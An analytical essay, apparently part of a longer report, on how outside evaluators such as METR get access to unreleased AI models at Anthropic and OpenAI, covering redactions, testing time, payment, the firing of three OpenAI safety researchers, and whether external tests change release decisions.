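Six METR employees have third-level access, which includes company computers and office space. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at the first level with a review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators at the upper two levels can publicly challenge a redaction, as long as they don't reveal what it covers.

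Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement, although it came out after the new terms were introduced. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company kept a veto but made no redactions.

Redactions can matter a great deal even when the evaluator controls the conclusions. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster and so increase the danger. That is a serious argument, but without the evidence the public has to trust METR.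 A government institute could check the unredacted version without publishing it.

Developers reveal less about how much time evaluators get. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during a limited window in March 2026, shortly before Anthropic announced the model in April. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports METR's estimate that the model could complete half of tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. A developer couldn't have learned from that test whether its model had passed, say, 24 hours. More time might not have helped much, because METR was also running out of sufficiently hard tasks.

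Payment gets even less attention. Seven of the evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined came from METR, Apollo or the British and American institutes, and none of the seven explained how the evaluators were chosen or paid. Anthropic now says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. This rules out the most obvious conflicts, but METR can feel pressure without taking a fee, because it needs the developer's permission to see anything unreleased. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which generally picks most of the board, could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but had not.

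### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Formal access is of limited use if employees are afraid to answer questions. This became a public concern in October 2026, after OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR published a detailed report on it in late August, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI had given one reason for the firing, "the way I communicated with METR", with no details and nothing in writing. Korbak added that talking to METR was part of the job, and suspected the real reason was months of raising concerns about monitoring AI agents. Balesni reported a similar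 complaint about talking too much to outside safety groups, and denied leaking the company's intellectual property. Wang warned that other staff would now be afraid to raise concerns.

OpenAI gave a different account in a note reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). The company's research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter, and that OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns. They also said the company was finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to placing them inside the company.

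The Wall Street Journal's sources said the three safety researchers fired by OpenAI had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, said the misconduct went further than that. Mowshowitz adds that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but few of them can have seen the evidence. The researchers' messages and the rules they were working under could settle whether they went beyond what OpenAI had allowed, but neither is public.

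Whoever is right, the case could make evaluations worse. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report alone, and someone had to decide how much to say in each answer. An employee who might lose their job over that decision will probably say less. Written rules on what a contact may share would protect both employees and the company's secrets. METR has also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

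### Restraint or reassurance?

These cases give good evidence that outside tests find faults, but much weaker evidence that they restrain developers. METR corrected Anthropic's account of its own training, and government testers found security flaws that OpenAI then fixed. However, none of the cases includes a finished model that a developer publicly delayed or withdrew because an outside evaluator objected. Some may still read the cases as showing that outside tests do both, while others may conclude that short tests, run late, mainly lend credibility to a decision the developer has already made.

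Some facts fit the second view. Anthropic released Opus 4 without Apollo's tests of the final version, and METR reviewed risk reports after the models were in use. When California accused OpenAI of withholding records, the company pointed to an independent report it had commissioned. But if developers mainly wanted endorsements, they would presumably give external evaluations more space in their system cards. The Future of Life Institute counted the pages on external evaluations in three 2025 cards and found 2 of 122 for Claude Opus 4, 5 of about 32 for OpenAI's o3, and half a page of 17 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Apollo's criticism made up much of Anthropic's two pages.

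METR's agreement with Anthropic's conclusions is weak evidence of whether METR is an honest reviewer or one that only wants to please the developer. Suppose an honest reviewer would agree 95% of the time when a model is low-risk, and a reviewer who only wanted to please the developer would always agree. Someone who thought the two equally likely, and then saw four agreements in a row, should raise the probability of the second only from 50% to 55%. METR's written objections are more informative, because a reviewer trying to please Anthropic would be unlikely to call its evidence inadequate.

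Dated records of release decisions would be far better evidence. Before an evaluator reports, the developer could write down its planned release date, its safeguards and its own view of the risks. After reading the report, it could record what it changed and why. The Apollo case shows why the first entry is essential. If a developer already knows about a fault and plans to fix it, the evaluator's report may appear to have prompted a fix that would have happened anyway.

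Researchers could then count the releases that developers delayed or altered. They would need to compare releases that drew serious objections with those that did not, since developers also postpone models for commercial reasons. Suppose evaluators raised serious objections to 10 of 40 releases, and developers delayed five of those 10 (50%) and six of the other 30 (20%). If objections had no effect, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still appear about 8% of the time. One company releases too few major models to give a clear answer quickly, so several would have to keep the same kind of record.
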